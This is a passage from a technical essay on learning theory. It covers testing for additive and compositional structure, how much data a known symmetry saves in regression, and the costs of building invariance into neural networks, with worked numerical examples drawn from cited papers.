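because both sides contain the same one-variable terms. An interaction between two variables generally breaks the equation whenever the swap moves one of them without the other, which happens half the time. Without noise, a single violation refutes additivity.

If each evaluation of f has independent noise of variance 1, one can measure the difference between the two sides twice and multiply the results, so that the noise averages out over many such products. If the coordinates are independent and interactions contribute 0.01 to the variance of f, each product has a mean of at least 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 4. Averaging 360,000 products puts the mean three standard errors above zero. This takes 2.9 million evaluations of f, regardless of D.

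The test requires choosing the inputs freely. With photographs, u would combine random pixels from two pictures, and f may have no meaningful value there. In an existing data set with 64 variables, four examples almost never form the necessary pattern. Instead, one can fit an additive model and measure its error on new examples. With s = 2 and a million training examples, the fit adds an error of only about 64·n^(−4/5) = 0.001. A million held-out examples are enough to measure the total error to within 0.0014, so one can detect interactions of variance 0.01 if the noise variance is known.

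Computation is a bigger obstacle than sample size to finding the order of the interactions, meaning how many variables interact at once. If every input is 1 or −1, any function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. Danhofer and colleagues cite a method by Peter Stobbe and Andreas Krause that recovers k nonzero weights from P candidate products using about k·(log P)⁴ examples. With 64 inputs, there are 2,081 products of at most two inputs, so recovering 10 weights takes about 34,000 examples if the constant factor is 1. Allowing products of any order raises P to 2^64 but the number of examples to only about 39 million. However, the method fits one coefficient per candidate, which is impossible for 2^64 candidates.

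To test whether f depends on a variable, one can draw a new value for that variable, keep the others, and see whether f changes. Multiplying two noisy measurements of the change removes the noise on average. Detecting a contribution of 0.01 to the variance takes about 360,000 evaluations. One can also redraw many variables at once, so if only two of 64 matter, repeated halving finds them in at most 22 tests. The test can miss some kinds of low-dimensional structure, because a function of one weighted sum, g(a·x), can depend on all 64 variables and still have d = 1.

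Deeper structure has testable consequences too. If x₁ and x₂ enter f only through a component h(x₁, x₂), the ratio of the partial derivatives of f with respect to x₁ and x₂ can't depend on any other variable, a criterion that the economist Wassily Leontief studied in 1947. For (x₁x₂ + x₃)² the ratio is x₂/x₁, so x₁ and x₂ form a group. For x₁x₃ + x₂ the ratio is x₃, which rules out that grouping. Noise makes these ratios hard to estimate. If each evaluation of f has noise variance 1, a derivative estimated from two points 0.1 apart has variance 200, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 at a single input takes 40,000 evaluations.

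All of these tests are much easier to run on a trained network, because we can evaluate it without noise at any input. But the result, like a network's Lipschitz constant, describes the network and not necessarily the target.

### Structure from outside the data

Knowing how the data were generated can replace much of the testing for compositional structure. Danhofer and colleagues point out that an efficiently computable function becomes learnable given training examples for each of its components. For the binary tree over 64 inputs, recording the 63 intermediate values turns one problem into 63 regressions, each with two variables, and removes the search over up to 10^89 arrangements of the inputs. A simulator's source code shows which intermediate values to record. For language models, Danhofer and colleagues suggest that written step-by-step solutions can supply these values.

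Sometimes the compositional structure is known even though the intermediate values are not. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so the designer fixes which inputs combine first. Poggio and Fraser treat the structure as known in this case, and conjecture that transformers learn the structure from data.

A scientific law can specify compositional structure even more precisely. The electrostatic energy of 64 charged particles depends on 192 coordinates, but under Coulomb's law it is a sum over 2,016 pairs of particles, and each term depends only on the two charges and the distance between them.

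If an assumed structure is slightly wrong, some error remains however much data there is. An additive model that misses interactions of variance 0.01 can't get its squared error below 0.01. It may still be the better choice, because its error comes within 0.001 of that limit after a million examples, far fewer than the guarantee from smoothness alone requires.

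## How much data a known symmetry saves

A symmetry often comes from knowledge outside the data. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the cat is further to the left, and rotating a molecule does not change its energy. If we know the symmetry exactly, we can calculate how many examples it saves.

### Orbits and the quotient space

A group is a set of transformations that contains the combination of any two of its members and the reverse of each one. The 64 cyclic shifts of a list of 64 numbers form a group. A shift by one place turns (x₁, x₂, …, x₆₄) into (x₂, …, x₆₄, x₁), and repeating it 64 times restores the original list. The rotations of 64-dimensional space about the origin also form a group, with infinitely many members.

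The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed copies. Under cyclic shifts, an orbit usually contains 64 points. Under rotations, it is the sphere of all points at the same distance from the origin. An invariant function is constant on each orbit, so we can treat it as a function on the quotient space, in which each orbit counts as one point. For rotations, the quotient space is a line, because the distance from the origin identifies the orbit. For cyclic shifts of three numbers, *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks* (Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano, 2019) describes the quotient of the unit cube as the points whose coordinates are in increasing or decreasing order. Every other point of the cube is a shifted copy of one of these. The region covers two of the six possible orderings, so it has a third of the cube's volume.

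The running example needs 10^32 cells with about 100 examples each. If f is invariant, the learner can pool the examples from all the cells that an orbit passes through. This reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of different cells on a typical orbit.

### More effective examples and fewer dimensions

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their inputs lie on a compact manifold, a space of finite extent that looks flat up close, such as a sphere. The learner uses an invariant kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs that stays the same when either input moves along its orbit. Kernel ridge regression then picks the function that best balances the fit to the examples against a penalty on rough functions. For an invariant target with s square-integrable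 derivatives, the expected squared error is at most of order

(σ²·V/n)^(2s/(2s+d)),

where σ² is the noise variance, and d and V are the dimension and volume of the quotient space. This is Stone's rate with d in place of D. For targets with more than d/2 derivatives, they also proved that no method, neural networks included, can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

A finite group leaves the dimension d equal to D and divides the volume by |G|, the number of transformations in the group, so the bound is the same as for n·|G| examples without symmetry. A continuous group can lower d, which changes the exponent. In general, d is D minus the dimension of the group, plus the dimension of the set of transformations that fix a point, taken at a point where that dimension is smallest. For example, the rotations of 64-dimensional space form a group of dimension 2,016, and those that fix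 a given nonzero point have dimension 1,953, so d = 64 − 2,016 + 1,953 = 1.

The table applies the formula to the running example, with s = 2, a target squared error of 0.01 and all constants set to 1.

| Symmetry of f | Dimension d | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 10^34 |
| 64 cyclic shifts | 64 | 1.6 × 10^32 |
| Separate rotations of 32 pairs of coordinates | 32 | 10^18 |
| All rotations, so that f depends only on the radius | 1 | 316 |

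These figures are illustrations outside the theorem's exact setting. The theorem assumes a space without a boundary, but the last two rows need a domain such as a ball, which has one, because rotations do not map the cube to itself. The theorem also requires a kernel whose functions have more than d/2 derivatives, which means more than 32 for the first two rows, though the target may be rougher. In a 64-dimensional unit ball, 99.9% of the volume lies at a radius above 0.9, so the 316 examples would provide almost no information about f near the centre, but that region has little effect on the average error.

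If the dimension stays at 64, a symmetry that cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 64 lowers the squared error at a fixed n by a factor of only 64^(1/17), or about 1.28. Halving the error would take a symmetry group with 131,072 members.

Removing a few dimensions also helps only moderately. Tahmasebi and Jegelka apply their theorem to clouds of points in three-dimensional space, where translations and rotations together remove six dimensions. For a molecule with 20 atoms, d falls from 60 to 54. With s = 2, this reduces the number of examples needed to halve the squared error from about 66,000 times as many to about 23,000 times as many.

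### Counting the invariant waves

The proof works by counting how many independent functions the learner has to estimate. Every compact manifold has its own set of waves, the eigenfunctions of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which generalizes the second derivative. Each wave has an eigenvalue λ that grows with its frequency. On the circle, the waves are the constant function, sin(kt) and cos(kt), where t is the angle, and the eigenvalue is k².

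1. Kernel ridge regression roughly keeps the waves with eigenvalues up to some cutoff λ and shrinks the others towards zero.
2. If f has s derivatives, the waves above the cutoff contribute a squared error of about λ^(−s).
3. Estimating the coefficient of each wave below the cutoff adds about σ²/n.
4. The number of waves below the cutoff is proportional to (volume)·λ^(dimension/2). This is Weyl's law, a classical result.
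5. Only invariant waves can appear in an invariant f. Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved that their number follows the same law, with the volume and dimension of the quotient space.
6. The total error is then about λ^(−s) + σ²·V·λ^(d/2)/n, and the best λ gives the rate above.

Suppose f is a function on the circle that does not change when we reflect the circle left to right. The reflection sends the angle t to π − t, which leaves sin(kt) unchanged for odd k and cos(kt) unchanged for even k. So for each k ≥ 1, one of the two waves is invariant. There are 21 waves up to k = 10, including the constant, and 11 of them are invariant. Weyl's law predicts 20 and 10.

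The hard part of the proof is that the quotient space may have an edge even if the original space has none. In this example, the quotient is a semicircle, whose two ends are the points that the reflection leaves in place. Weyl's law for a space with an edge needs a condition on how the waves behave at the edge. Tahmasebi and Jegelka showed that smooth invariant functions always have zero slope across the edge, just as a smooth function with mirror symmetry can't be rising or falling as it crosses the mirror.

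Weyl's law is accurate only for large λ. When n is small, the error term can be larger than the main term, which matters a great deal for large groups.

### Why all permutations do not give a factor of 64!

If f does not depend on the order of its 64 inputs, the group contains all 64! permutations, or about 10^89. Tahmasebi and Jegelka list this factorial reduction in sample size for learning from sets. Taken at face value, it would cut 10^34 examples to 10^(−55), which is less than one.

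The running example has only about 10^32 cells, so the 10^89 points in an orbit can't all lie in different cells. Suppose we divide each axis into three intervals, which is close to the resolution of the running example. Swapping two coordinates in the same interval leaves the cell unchanged, and with 64 coordinates and three intervals there are always many such pairs. Up to reordering, a cell is determined by how many coordinates fall in each interval, which leaves 2,145 distinct cells. At 100 examples per cell, we need about 200,000 examples. Permutation symmetry therefore reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 10^27, which is a huge saving but far smaller than the size of the orbit.

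By the same count, the full factor of 64! appears only when most cells have 64! distinct copies, so their 64 coordinates must usually fall into different intervals. Getting within a factor of two of 64! takes about 2,900 intervals per axis, and that leaves more than 10^132 cells even after dividing by 64!. For the 64 cyclic shifts, three intervals per axis are enough to give all but a tiny fraction of the cells 64 distinct shifted copies.

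Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, analysed this delay for kernel ridge regression on the sphere, with D fixed and n growing. The waves on a sphere are polynomials, and the gain depends on the share of them that is invariant. For every finite group G of permutations, this share tends to 1/|G| as the degree k grows, at a speed that depends on how many cycles each permutation has. A cycle is a set of coordinates that the permutation moves around in a ring, and an unmoved coordinate counts as its own cycle. Every cyclic shift of 64 coordinates, except the one that moves nothing, has at most 32 cycles, and the share's excess over 1/64 falls at least as fast as k^(−26). A swap of two coordinates has 63 cycles, and its contribution falls only like 1/k.

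As n grows, the learner uses higher degrees, so the gain rises towards |G|. In one of Bietti and colleagues' experiments with D = 12, the target was invariant under cyclic shifts within blocks of coordinates. With two blocks of six, the group has 36 members, and with six blocks of two it has 64. The benefit of the larger group appeared only at larger sample sizes, as the theory predicts. They also stress that a finite group does not remove the curse of dimensionality. For Lipschitz targets, their rate is n^(−2/(D+1)) with or without the symmetry.

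At low degrees, one can count the polynomials directly. Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invariant Kernels* that the number of linearly independent permutation-invariant polynomials of a given degree does not depend on D once D is at least that degree. There are four up to degree 2: the constant, the sum of the inputs, the square of that sum, and the sum of the squares. The table gives the counts for D = 64.

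| Highest degree | All polynomials | Invariant under 64 shifts | Gain | Invariant under all permutations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 2 | 32.5 | 2 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 2,145 | 35 | 61 | 4 | 536 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 750 | 64 | 7 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 11,238,513 | 175,612 | 64 | 19 | 592,000 |

The squared error of least squares is roughly the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of examples. With noise of variance 1, learning a cubic polynomial to a squared error of 0.01 therefore takes about 4.8 million examples without symmetry, 75,000 with invariance to cyclic shifts and 700 with invariance to all permutations.

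### The exact gain for linear models

For linear functions, there is an exact formula. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) compare ordinary least squares with the same solution after averaging its weights over the group. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is linear and invariant, and the noise variance is σ². For n > D + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly

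σ²·a/(n − D − 1),

where a is the dimension of the set of weight vectors that average to zero over the group.

For a linear model, the gain from a symmetry depends on how many independent constraints it puts on the weights, not on the size of the group. A linear function that is invariant under permutations must give every input the same weight, so a = D − 1. With D = 64, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, averaging over the permutations lowers the error from 0.068 to 0.001. The 64 cyclic shifts also force all weights to be equal, so they give the same gain as the roughly 10^89 permutations. If the symmetry is a change of sign of x₁, the group has two members and forces only one weight to be zero, so the error falls by 1/64 of its value.

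The benefit remains even without noise. With 32 noise-free examples for 64 weights, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares returns the shortest. If the target's weight vector has length 1, the expected error of this solution is 0.5. Averaging over permutations reduces the expected error to 0.26.

Elesedy and Zaidi also proved a result for any predictor, including nonlinear ones. If the input distribution is invariant, every function splits into two orthogonal parts, one invariant and one that averages to zero over each orbit. Averaging a predictor's outputs over the group removes the second part. When f is invariant, this lowers the squared error by exactly that part's mean square, so averaging never hurts, but it helps only as much as the trained predictor violates the symmetry.

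### When averaging the outputs is not enough

A kernel method trained on high-dimensional data can have a large error even if it violates the symmetry very little. In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) studied inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere or over vectors of 1s and −1s, with n growing like a power of D. If n lies well between D² and D³, a standard kernel learns essentially only the degree-2 polynomial part of f. That part is already invariant, so averaging the outputs over the group changes almost nothing. The error comes from the higher-degree part of f, which the kernel has not learned.

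An invariant kernel performs better because it uses no examples to estimate polynomials that can't occur in f. For cyclic shifts, Mei and colleagues proved that it learns the degree-3 part once n is well above D², instead of D³. In general, if the symmetry reduces the number of independent polynomials of each degree by a factor of D^α, the number of examples needed falls by the same factor. For two-dimensional images shifted along only one axis, α = 1/2. For continuous translation of signals made of a fixed number of frequencies, α = 1, so the saving is a factor of D even though the group is infinite.

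The theorems cover groups with α up to 1, which excludes the full permutation group. They also assume a polynomial activation, except for one-dimensional cyclic shifts, where the activation only has to satisfy smoothness and growth conditions. The same factor applies to the number of random features, which are units whose inner weights stay at their random starting values.

Another way to use a symmetry is data augmentation, which adds every transformed copy of each example to the training set. Mei and colleagues cite a proof that, for kernel ridge regression and a finite group, this gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel. Augmentation takes more computation, since 1,000 examples and 64 shifts produce a kernel matrix with 64,000 rows instead of 1,000.

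Mei and colleagues tested the prediction with D = 30 and three cyclic targets of degree 1, 2 and 3. The standard kernel's error dropped at sample sizes of order D, D² and D³, and the cyclic kernel's at order 1, D and D². The cyclic kernel also needed far fewer examples on MNIST digits with random cyclic shifts. The gain there grew in proportion to the number of frequencies kept in the images, then levelled off because the remaining frequencies carry little variance.

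### From kernels to trained networks

The lower bound by Tahmasebi and Jegelka applies to every method, so no network can save more samples than the quotient space allows over the whole class of invariant functions with more than d/2 derivatives. The upper bounds are harder to apply to networks because they assume a kernel method. A very wide network whose weights barely change during training behaves like a kernel method with the neural tangent kernel. The theorem by Mei and colleagues covers this kernel for a convolutional network with one hidden layer that averages over all positions and has filters spanning the whole image. Practical networks use small filters, and the theorem does not apply to networks that learn their features.

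For deep ReLU networks, Sannai and colleagues bounded the largest gap between training error and expected error over all invariant networks. For all permutations, the main term of their bound is of order

√(1/(D!·n^(2/D))),

so the symmetry divides it by √(D!). The proof divides the number of cells in the cube by D!, which is valid only for small enough cells. With D = 64 and cells of side 0.1, the division gives 10^64/10^89, again less than one cell, so the factor √(64!) has the same problem as before. The main term also falls extremely slowly with n.

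Other bounds for networks show smaller gains. *Generalization Bounds for Equivariant Networks on Markov Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that invariance can shrink the generalization error by a factor of up to √|G|. If the error falls like n^(−1/2), the full factor has the same effect as |G| times as many examples. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) considers shallow networks that average each unit over the group. The symmetry multiplies their approximation error by a factor between about 1/|G| and 1, depending on the group and the activation. It does not change the bound on the estimation error, though assumptions about the input distribution might improve that bound.

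### Measuring the gain in small networks

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the factor |G| on trained networks. The inputs are points in a ring-shaped region of the plane, and the label depends on whether cos(m·t) is positive, where t is the point's angle. Rotating a point by 1/m of a full turn does not change its label, so |G| = m. Adly varied m from 1 to 12 and trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The invariant version passes all m rotated copies of an input through the same network and averages the outputs. For each network and each m, Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy, trying sizes that doubled from 50 to 6,400.

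With 12 petals, the ordinary network needed 6,400 examples and the invariant one needed 400. The ratio of 16 is close to the theoretical 12, and the sample sizes tested didn't allow a ratio between 8 and 16. Both networks needed more examples as the number of petals, m, grew, because the pattern became harder to learn. Adly therefore fitted the ratio of the two sample sizes as a power of m. The estimated exponent was 1.28, compared with a theoretical value of 1.

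The estimated exponent is very uncertain. Resampling only the seven group sizes gives an interval from 0.92 to 2.05, but also resampling the training runs gives −0.63 to 1.72, which includes no gain. A replication on a finer grid gave −0.82 with an even wider interval, partly because the grid stopped at 1,600 examples, before the ordinary network reached the target accuracy. The exponent also depended on that target, falling from 0.96 at 70% to 0.14 at 85%. Adly chose the ratio as the main measure after seeing the data and describes the study as exploratory. The results support a saving that grows with the group, but they can't confirm that it is proportional to |G|.

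In one control experiment, a network averaged over the same number of rotations, but with angles 0.7 times the correct ones. Its exponent was −0.77, significantly worse than with the correct group (a difference of 1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26). Imposing this false symmetry also appeared to be worse than imposing none, but the interval for that comparison includes zero. In another control, ordinary weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, gave an exponent of −0.04. The benefit therefore came from averaging over the correct rotations, not from averaging in general or from a general restriction on the network.

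Adly also trained a network on all the rotated copies but tested it on only one copy of each input. In the main experiment, this network never reached 80% accuracy for three or more petals. When it also averaged over the rotations at test time, it matched the invariant network exactly, because the two then perform the same computation.

The invariant network needs far fewer examples but saves little computation. For 12 petals, it evaluates each of its 400 examples 12 times, so one pass through the training set takes 4,800 evaluations, compared with 6,400 for the ordinary network.

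## What it costs to build a symmetry into a network

Averaging a network's outputs over the group, as Adly did, is one of four common ways to make the network invariant. One can also share weights within each layer so that transforming the input only rearranges the layer's units. A third way is to compute features that are the same for all transformed copies of an input and pass them to an ordinary network. Finally, one can replace each input with a standard representative of its orbit, for example by sorting a list. The table compares the costs for functions of 64 numbers.

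| Method | Invariant to 64 cyclic shifts | Invariant to all orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 64 runs of the network | 10^89 runs | Large groups |
| Weight sharing | 64 copies of each hidden unit | 64 copies, or up to 10^89 for a unit with unequal weights | More units than an unrestricted network |
| Invariant features | 128 features, one run | 128 features, one run | Different orbits can have nearly equal features |
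| Standard representative | One run | One run after sorting | Often discontinuous |

### Averaging and the transfer of rates

The average of a network φ over a finite group G is

(1/|G|) · (sum of φ(gx) over all g in G).

Transforming x only reorders the terms, so the average is invariant. Suppose that f is invariant and that φ is within ε of f everywhere. Then φ(gx) is within ε of f(gx) = f(x) for every g, so the average is also within ε of f(x). Averaging therefore never raises the worst-case error, and every approximation rate for ordinary networks also holds for averaged ones. For example, Nagler's networks keep their rate and number of parameters when we average them over 64 shifts, but they take 64 times as long to run.

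Earlier work on invariant networks mostly proved that a suitable network exists. In 2017 Manzil Zaheer and colleagues proved this for Deep Sets, a network for sets, and Charles Qi and colleagues proved it for PointNet, a similar network. Haggai Maron and colleagues, and separately Yarotsky, then proved universality for other invariant networks, and Siamak Ravanbakhsh gave a proof by group averaging in 2020. None of these results included an approximation rate. Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026) knew of earlier rates only for permutations. In *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, they proved rates for several architectures when the target has smoothness s ≤ 1.

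They also found that, in the cases they studied, an invariant network does not need fewer parameters than an ordinary one to approximate an invariant function, up to constants and logarithms. For n points in three dimensions and a function that is invariant to translations, rotations and reflections, both kinds of network need about ε^(−(3n−6)/(2s)) parameters. With 20 atoms, s = 1, ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, that is 10^27 parameters, compared with 10^30 for a general function of 60 variables.

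An ordinary network can use the symmetry by undoing the transformation itself. In the proof by Siegel and colleagues, the network builds perpendicular axes from a few of the points and expresses the whole cloud in these axes. The products, quotients and square roots this requires add only a power of log(1/ε) to the size. Sorting is even easier, because a ReLU network can do it exactly using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Siegel and colleagues conclude that built-in symmetry probably helps in practice by reducing the data needed and making training easier. They add that asymptotic rates ignore constants and may miss differences at realistic sizes.

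### Averaging the units of a shallow network

For shallow networks, averaging can also improve the constant in the approximation bound. In *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (September 2025), Yahong Yang and Wei Zhu average each of N hidden units over the group. For an invariant target with norm B in their version of Barron's class, the squared error of the best such ReLU network is at most

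3δB²/N.

Without averaging, the same bound holds with δ = 1. The factor δ comes from Barron's sampling argument, which bounds the squared error by the mean square of a randomly drawn unit, divided by N. An averaged unit still has mean f(x), but its mean square may be smaller. Yang and Zhu define δ as the largest possible ratio of the two mean squares, over all inputs and all permitted distributions of units, and cap it at 1.

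The group of four quarter turns acting on the square with corners (±1, ±1) is a favourable case. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3/2) is positive only in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), and its three rotated copies are positive only in the matching triangles at the other corners. At x = (0.9, 0.8) the unit equals 0.2 and the rotated copies are zero, so the averaged unit equals 0.05. If the four copies are equally likely to be drawn, an ordinary unit has mean square 0.2²/4 = 0.01 at this point, and an averaged one has 0.05² = 0.0025. Their ratio gives δ = 1/4, which is 1/|G|.

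The equal weighting is essential. If the distribution contained only the first copy, an ordinary unit would be zero at the other three corners while the averaged unit would not. The ratio would then be unbounded, and the cap would set δ to 1.

The condition that makes δ small also restricts the target. The copies of ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) do not overlap if −b is at least as large as both |w₁| and |w₂|. But every such unit, and therefore every function built from these units, is zero wherever |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, which is half of the square.

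Even in the favourable case, averaging reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. With B = 1, the bound reaches 0.01 with 300 ordinary units or 75 averaged ones. Each averaged unit evaluates the ReLU four times, so both networks need 300 ReLU evaluations, but the averaged network has 300 parameters instead of 1,200.

Suppose the symmetry swaps the two coordinates of the unit square and the activation is nonzero only on a bounded interval. An unfavourable case is a unit that depends only on x₁ + x₂ and is nonzero only where this sum is below 1/2. The swap leaves this unit unchanged, so averaging does nothing and δ = 1. If a unit is nonzero only near the corner (1, 0), its swapped copy is nonzero only near (0, 1), and δ is about 1/2.

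Yang and Zhu extend this second example to all permutations of D coordinates and give δ ≈ 1/D! as the best case. They assume that a unit is nonzero only in one small cell of the cube, whose D coordinates are all different. This is impossible for D ≥ 3, because a unit depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. It is therefore nonzero on a slab of the cube, and a slab fits inside a single small cell only at a corner. A corner cell has at most two different coordinates, so for D = 64 it has at most about 10^18 distinct copies under permutations, far fewer than the 64! ≈ 10^89 needed for δ ≈ 1/D!.

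The estimation term does not grow with |G|, although each averaged unit contains |G| copies. Yang and Zhu bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. When the vector of a unit's |G| copies changes, their average changes by at most 1/√|G| times the Euclidean length of that change. The proof then assigns each copy its own random signs, which raises the bound by a factor of √|G| and cancels the 1/√|G|. The resulting bound is proportional to √(log(2D+2)/n), the same as without the symmetry.

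The theorem therefore guarantees that the symmetry reduces the width needed, but not that it reduces the number of examples needed. Its full bound has a term proportional to the weight penalty λ and, if the data are noisy, another proportional to 1/(λ√n). The best λ gives an error bound of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, and the symmetry no longer affects this bound once the network is wide enough. Kernel theory shows that symmetry can reduce the number of examples needed, but it relies on assumptions about the input distribution that Yang and Zhu do not make.

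### What weight sharing costs in expressive power

In a layer with shared weights, transforming the input permutes the values of the hidden units, and units that exchange values have equal output weights. A convolutional layer does this for shifts by applying the same filter at every position. With the ReLU, the transformation can only permute the values and rescale them by positive factors, because any other mixing of units doesn't commute with the activation. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1.

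Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, studied what this restriction costs in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no added constants. Their example is the function

max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|),

which doesn't change if we swap a and b or reverse both signs. It equals

ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a),

so three units are enough. Reversing the signs turns these into three different units, ReLU(−a), ReLU(b) and ReLU(a − b), which happen to have the same sum. The network's output is invariant, but its hidden layer isn't equivariant, because the units don't trade places.

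With shared weights, the network needs six units. The function's slope changes across three lines, a = 0, b = 0 and a = b, and each line requires a unit. Reversing the signs must map every unit to another unit in the network, so each of the three also needs its opposite. Half the sum of the six units equals the target exactly.

With a single unit the restriction is even more severe. The unit must take the same value at x and −x to be invariant, but it is zero at one of them, so the only invariant one-unit network is the zero function. An unrestricted unit such as ReLU(a) gets closer to the target.

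Chen and colleagues also proved how much extra size makes up for the loss:

- Doubling the number of units is enough to reproduce any invariant function that an unrestricted network with one hidden layer represents exactly. The reason is that each line or hyperplane where the slope changes needs at most two opposite units.
- If the unrestricted network only approximates an invariant target, |G| times as many units are enough to match its mean squared error, provided the input distribution is also invariant. The proof averages the unrestricted network over the group, which, as Elesedy and Zaidi showed, never increases the error.

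The extra units don't add free parameters, because the copies share their weights. In the example, the six-unit network has five free parameters, while an unrestricted three-unit network has nine. Chen and colleagues suggest that the six-unit network should therefore generalize better, but one example's parameter count is weak evidence for that. The factor |G| is manageable only for small groups.

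### Invariant features

An invariant feature takes the same value on the whole orbit of an input x, meaning all its transformed copies under the group. A max filter is a general way to build one. It returns the largest inner product between a fixed template z and any copy of x. For a finite group of rotations, reflections or permutations of D coordinates, 2D generic templates are enough to tell all orbits apart. With D = 64 and the group of 64 cyclic shifts, that means 128 filters, each taking 64 inner products. For the group of all permutations, sorting x and z and taking their inner product gives the filter's value.

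Features that tell orbits apart do not guarantee a good rate. For example, the sum and product identify an unordered pair of numbers. But the pairs (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49) have the same sum, and their products differ by only 0.0001. A Lipschitz target can change by 0.01 between them, so a network that takes the sum and product as input would need a slope of 100. Sorting the pair avoids this problem because the sorted lists differ by 0.01.

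Siegel and colleagues therefore require features that neither stretch nor shrink distances between orbits by more than constant factors, a condition that max filters satisfy for finite groups. An ordinary ReLU network applied to such features then needs about ε^(−d/(2s)) parameters, where d is the dimension of the quotient space, even if there are more than d features. The constant depends on how much the features distort distances.

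### How wide a sum over a set must be

Deep Sets is the best-known network with invariant features. It applies the same network Φ to each of the n elements of a set, adds the resulting vectors, and passes the sum to a second network. The order of the elements doesn't affect the output because it doesn't affect the sum. The open question was how many numbers the summed vector must contain.

For exact representation of every continuous function of n numbers, it needs at least n. The maximum is among the functions that need all n, but it is also easy to approximate. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, from 2021, shows that a single summed number is enough for that. The formula

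(1/a) · log(e^(ax₁) + … + e^(axₙ))

exceeds the maximum by at most log(n)/a. For n = 64 and a = 100, the error is at most 0.042, but the sum can be as large as 10^45. Other functions are much harder. With too few summed numbers, the worst-case error for some of them is no better than that of a constant.

*Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (2026) studies networks that apply a first network to each point and sum the outputs. It proves that each output must contain at least d(n − 1) numbers to approximate all continuous permutation-invariant functions of n points in d dimensions. Siegel and colleagues showed that 2dn + 1 numbers are enough, even for the optimal rate when s ≤ 1 and n ≥ 4. For 20 atoms in three dimensions, the two bounds are 57 and 121. Applying the first network to ordered pairs of points reduces the lower bound to 4, but four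 numbers have not been proved sufficient, and the number of evaluations rises from 20 to 380.

The construction behind the upper bound works as follows:

1. Divide the space into cells and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Φ maps a point in cell k to (n+1)^k.
2. The sum, written in base n + 1, then lists how many points lie in each cell. Three points in cells 0, 2 and 2 give 1 + 16 + 16 = 33, which is 201 in base 4. No digit can overflow, because there are only n points.
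3. The second network extracts the digits and looks up a stored value of f for that arrangement of points.
4. Φ must be continuous, so it gives wrong values near cell borders. Taking the median over shifted grids corrects this, as it does in the Taylor network. Each point is near a border in at most d of the grids, so at most dn grids fail and 2dn + 1 are enough.

The symmetry reduces the number of entries the lookup needs. For 64 numbers, a Lipschitz target and an error of 0.1, each grid has 11 cells per axis. Ignoring order, there are about 7 × 10^11 ways to distribute 64 numbers over 11 cells, compared with 4 × 10^66 cells in the full 64-dimensional grid.

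Such a narrow sum needs very high numerical precision. For 20 atoms and the same accuracy, there are 11³ = 1,331 cells, and the sums can reach 21^1331, or about 10^1760. The largest double-precision number is about 10^308. As in bit extraction, the information is stored in the digits instead of in the width. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) reports a result that some functions need a width exponential in n and d, and a later one that polynomial width is enough. Neither width accounts for how many digits each number needs.

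### Standard representatives and their jumps

Choosing a standard representative, also called canonicalization, takes only one run of the network. The transfer argument still applies, because f has the same value at x and at its representative. But the representative may jump when x changes slightly. Suppose we sort the points (0.50, 0) and (0.51, 1) by their first coordinate. Moving the first point to (0.52, 0) reverses their order, so two of the network's inputs jump by 1.

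If the network is within ε of a continuous f everywhere, its output can jump by at most 2ε, so these jumps don't worsen the approximation rate. A trained network isn't guaranteed to be this close to f away from its training examples, and its output can jump by much more there.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that often no choice of representative avoids the jumps. The simplest case is a pair of opposite points v and −v on a circle, where order doesn't matter. A representative lists one of them first, say v. If we rotate the pair by half a turn and the choice never jumps, the point listed first moves from v to −v. But the pair is now the same as at the start, so v should be listed first again. The theorem covers permutations of two or more points in at least two dimensions, and rotations of n points in d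 dimensions if n ≥ d ≥ 2.

Sorting a list of numbers is continuous because two numbers can trade places only when they are equal, and swapping equal numbers doesn't change the list. For cyclic shifts of 64 numbers, however, every rule for choosing one representative from all the shifted versions of a list is discontinuous somewhere. For example, the rule of starting the list at its largest entry jumps when two entries tie for largest.

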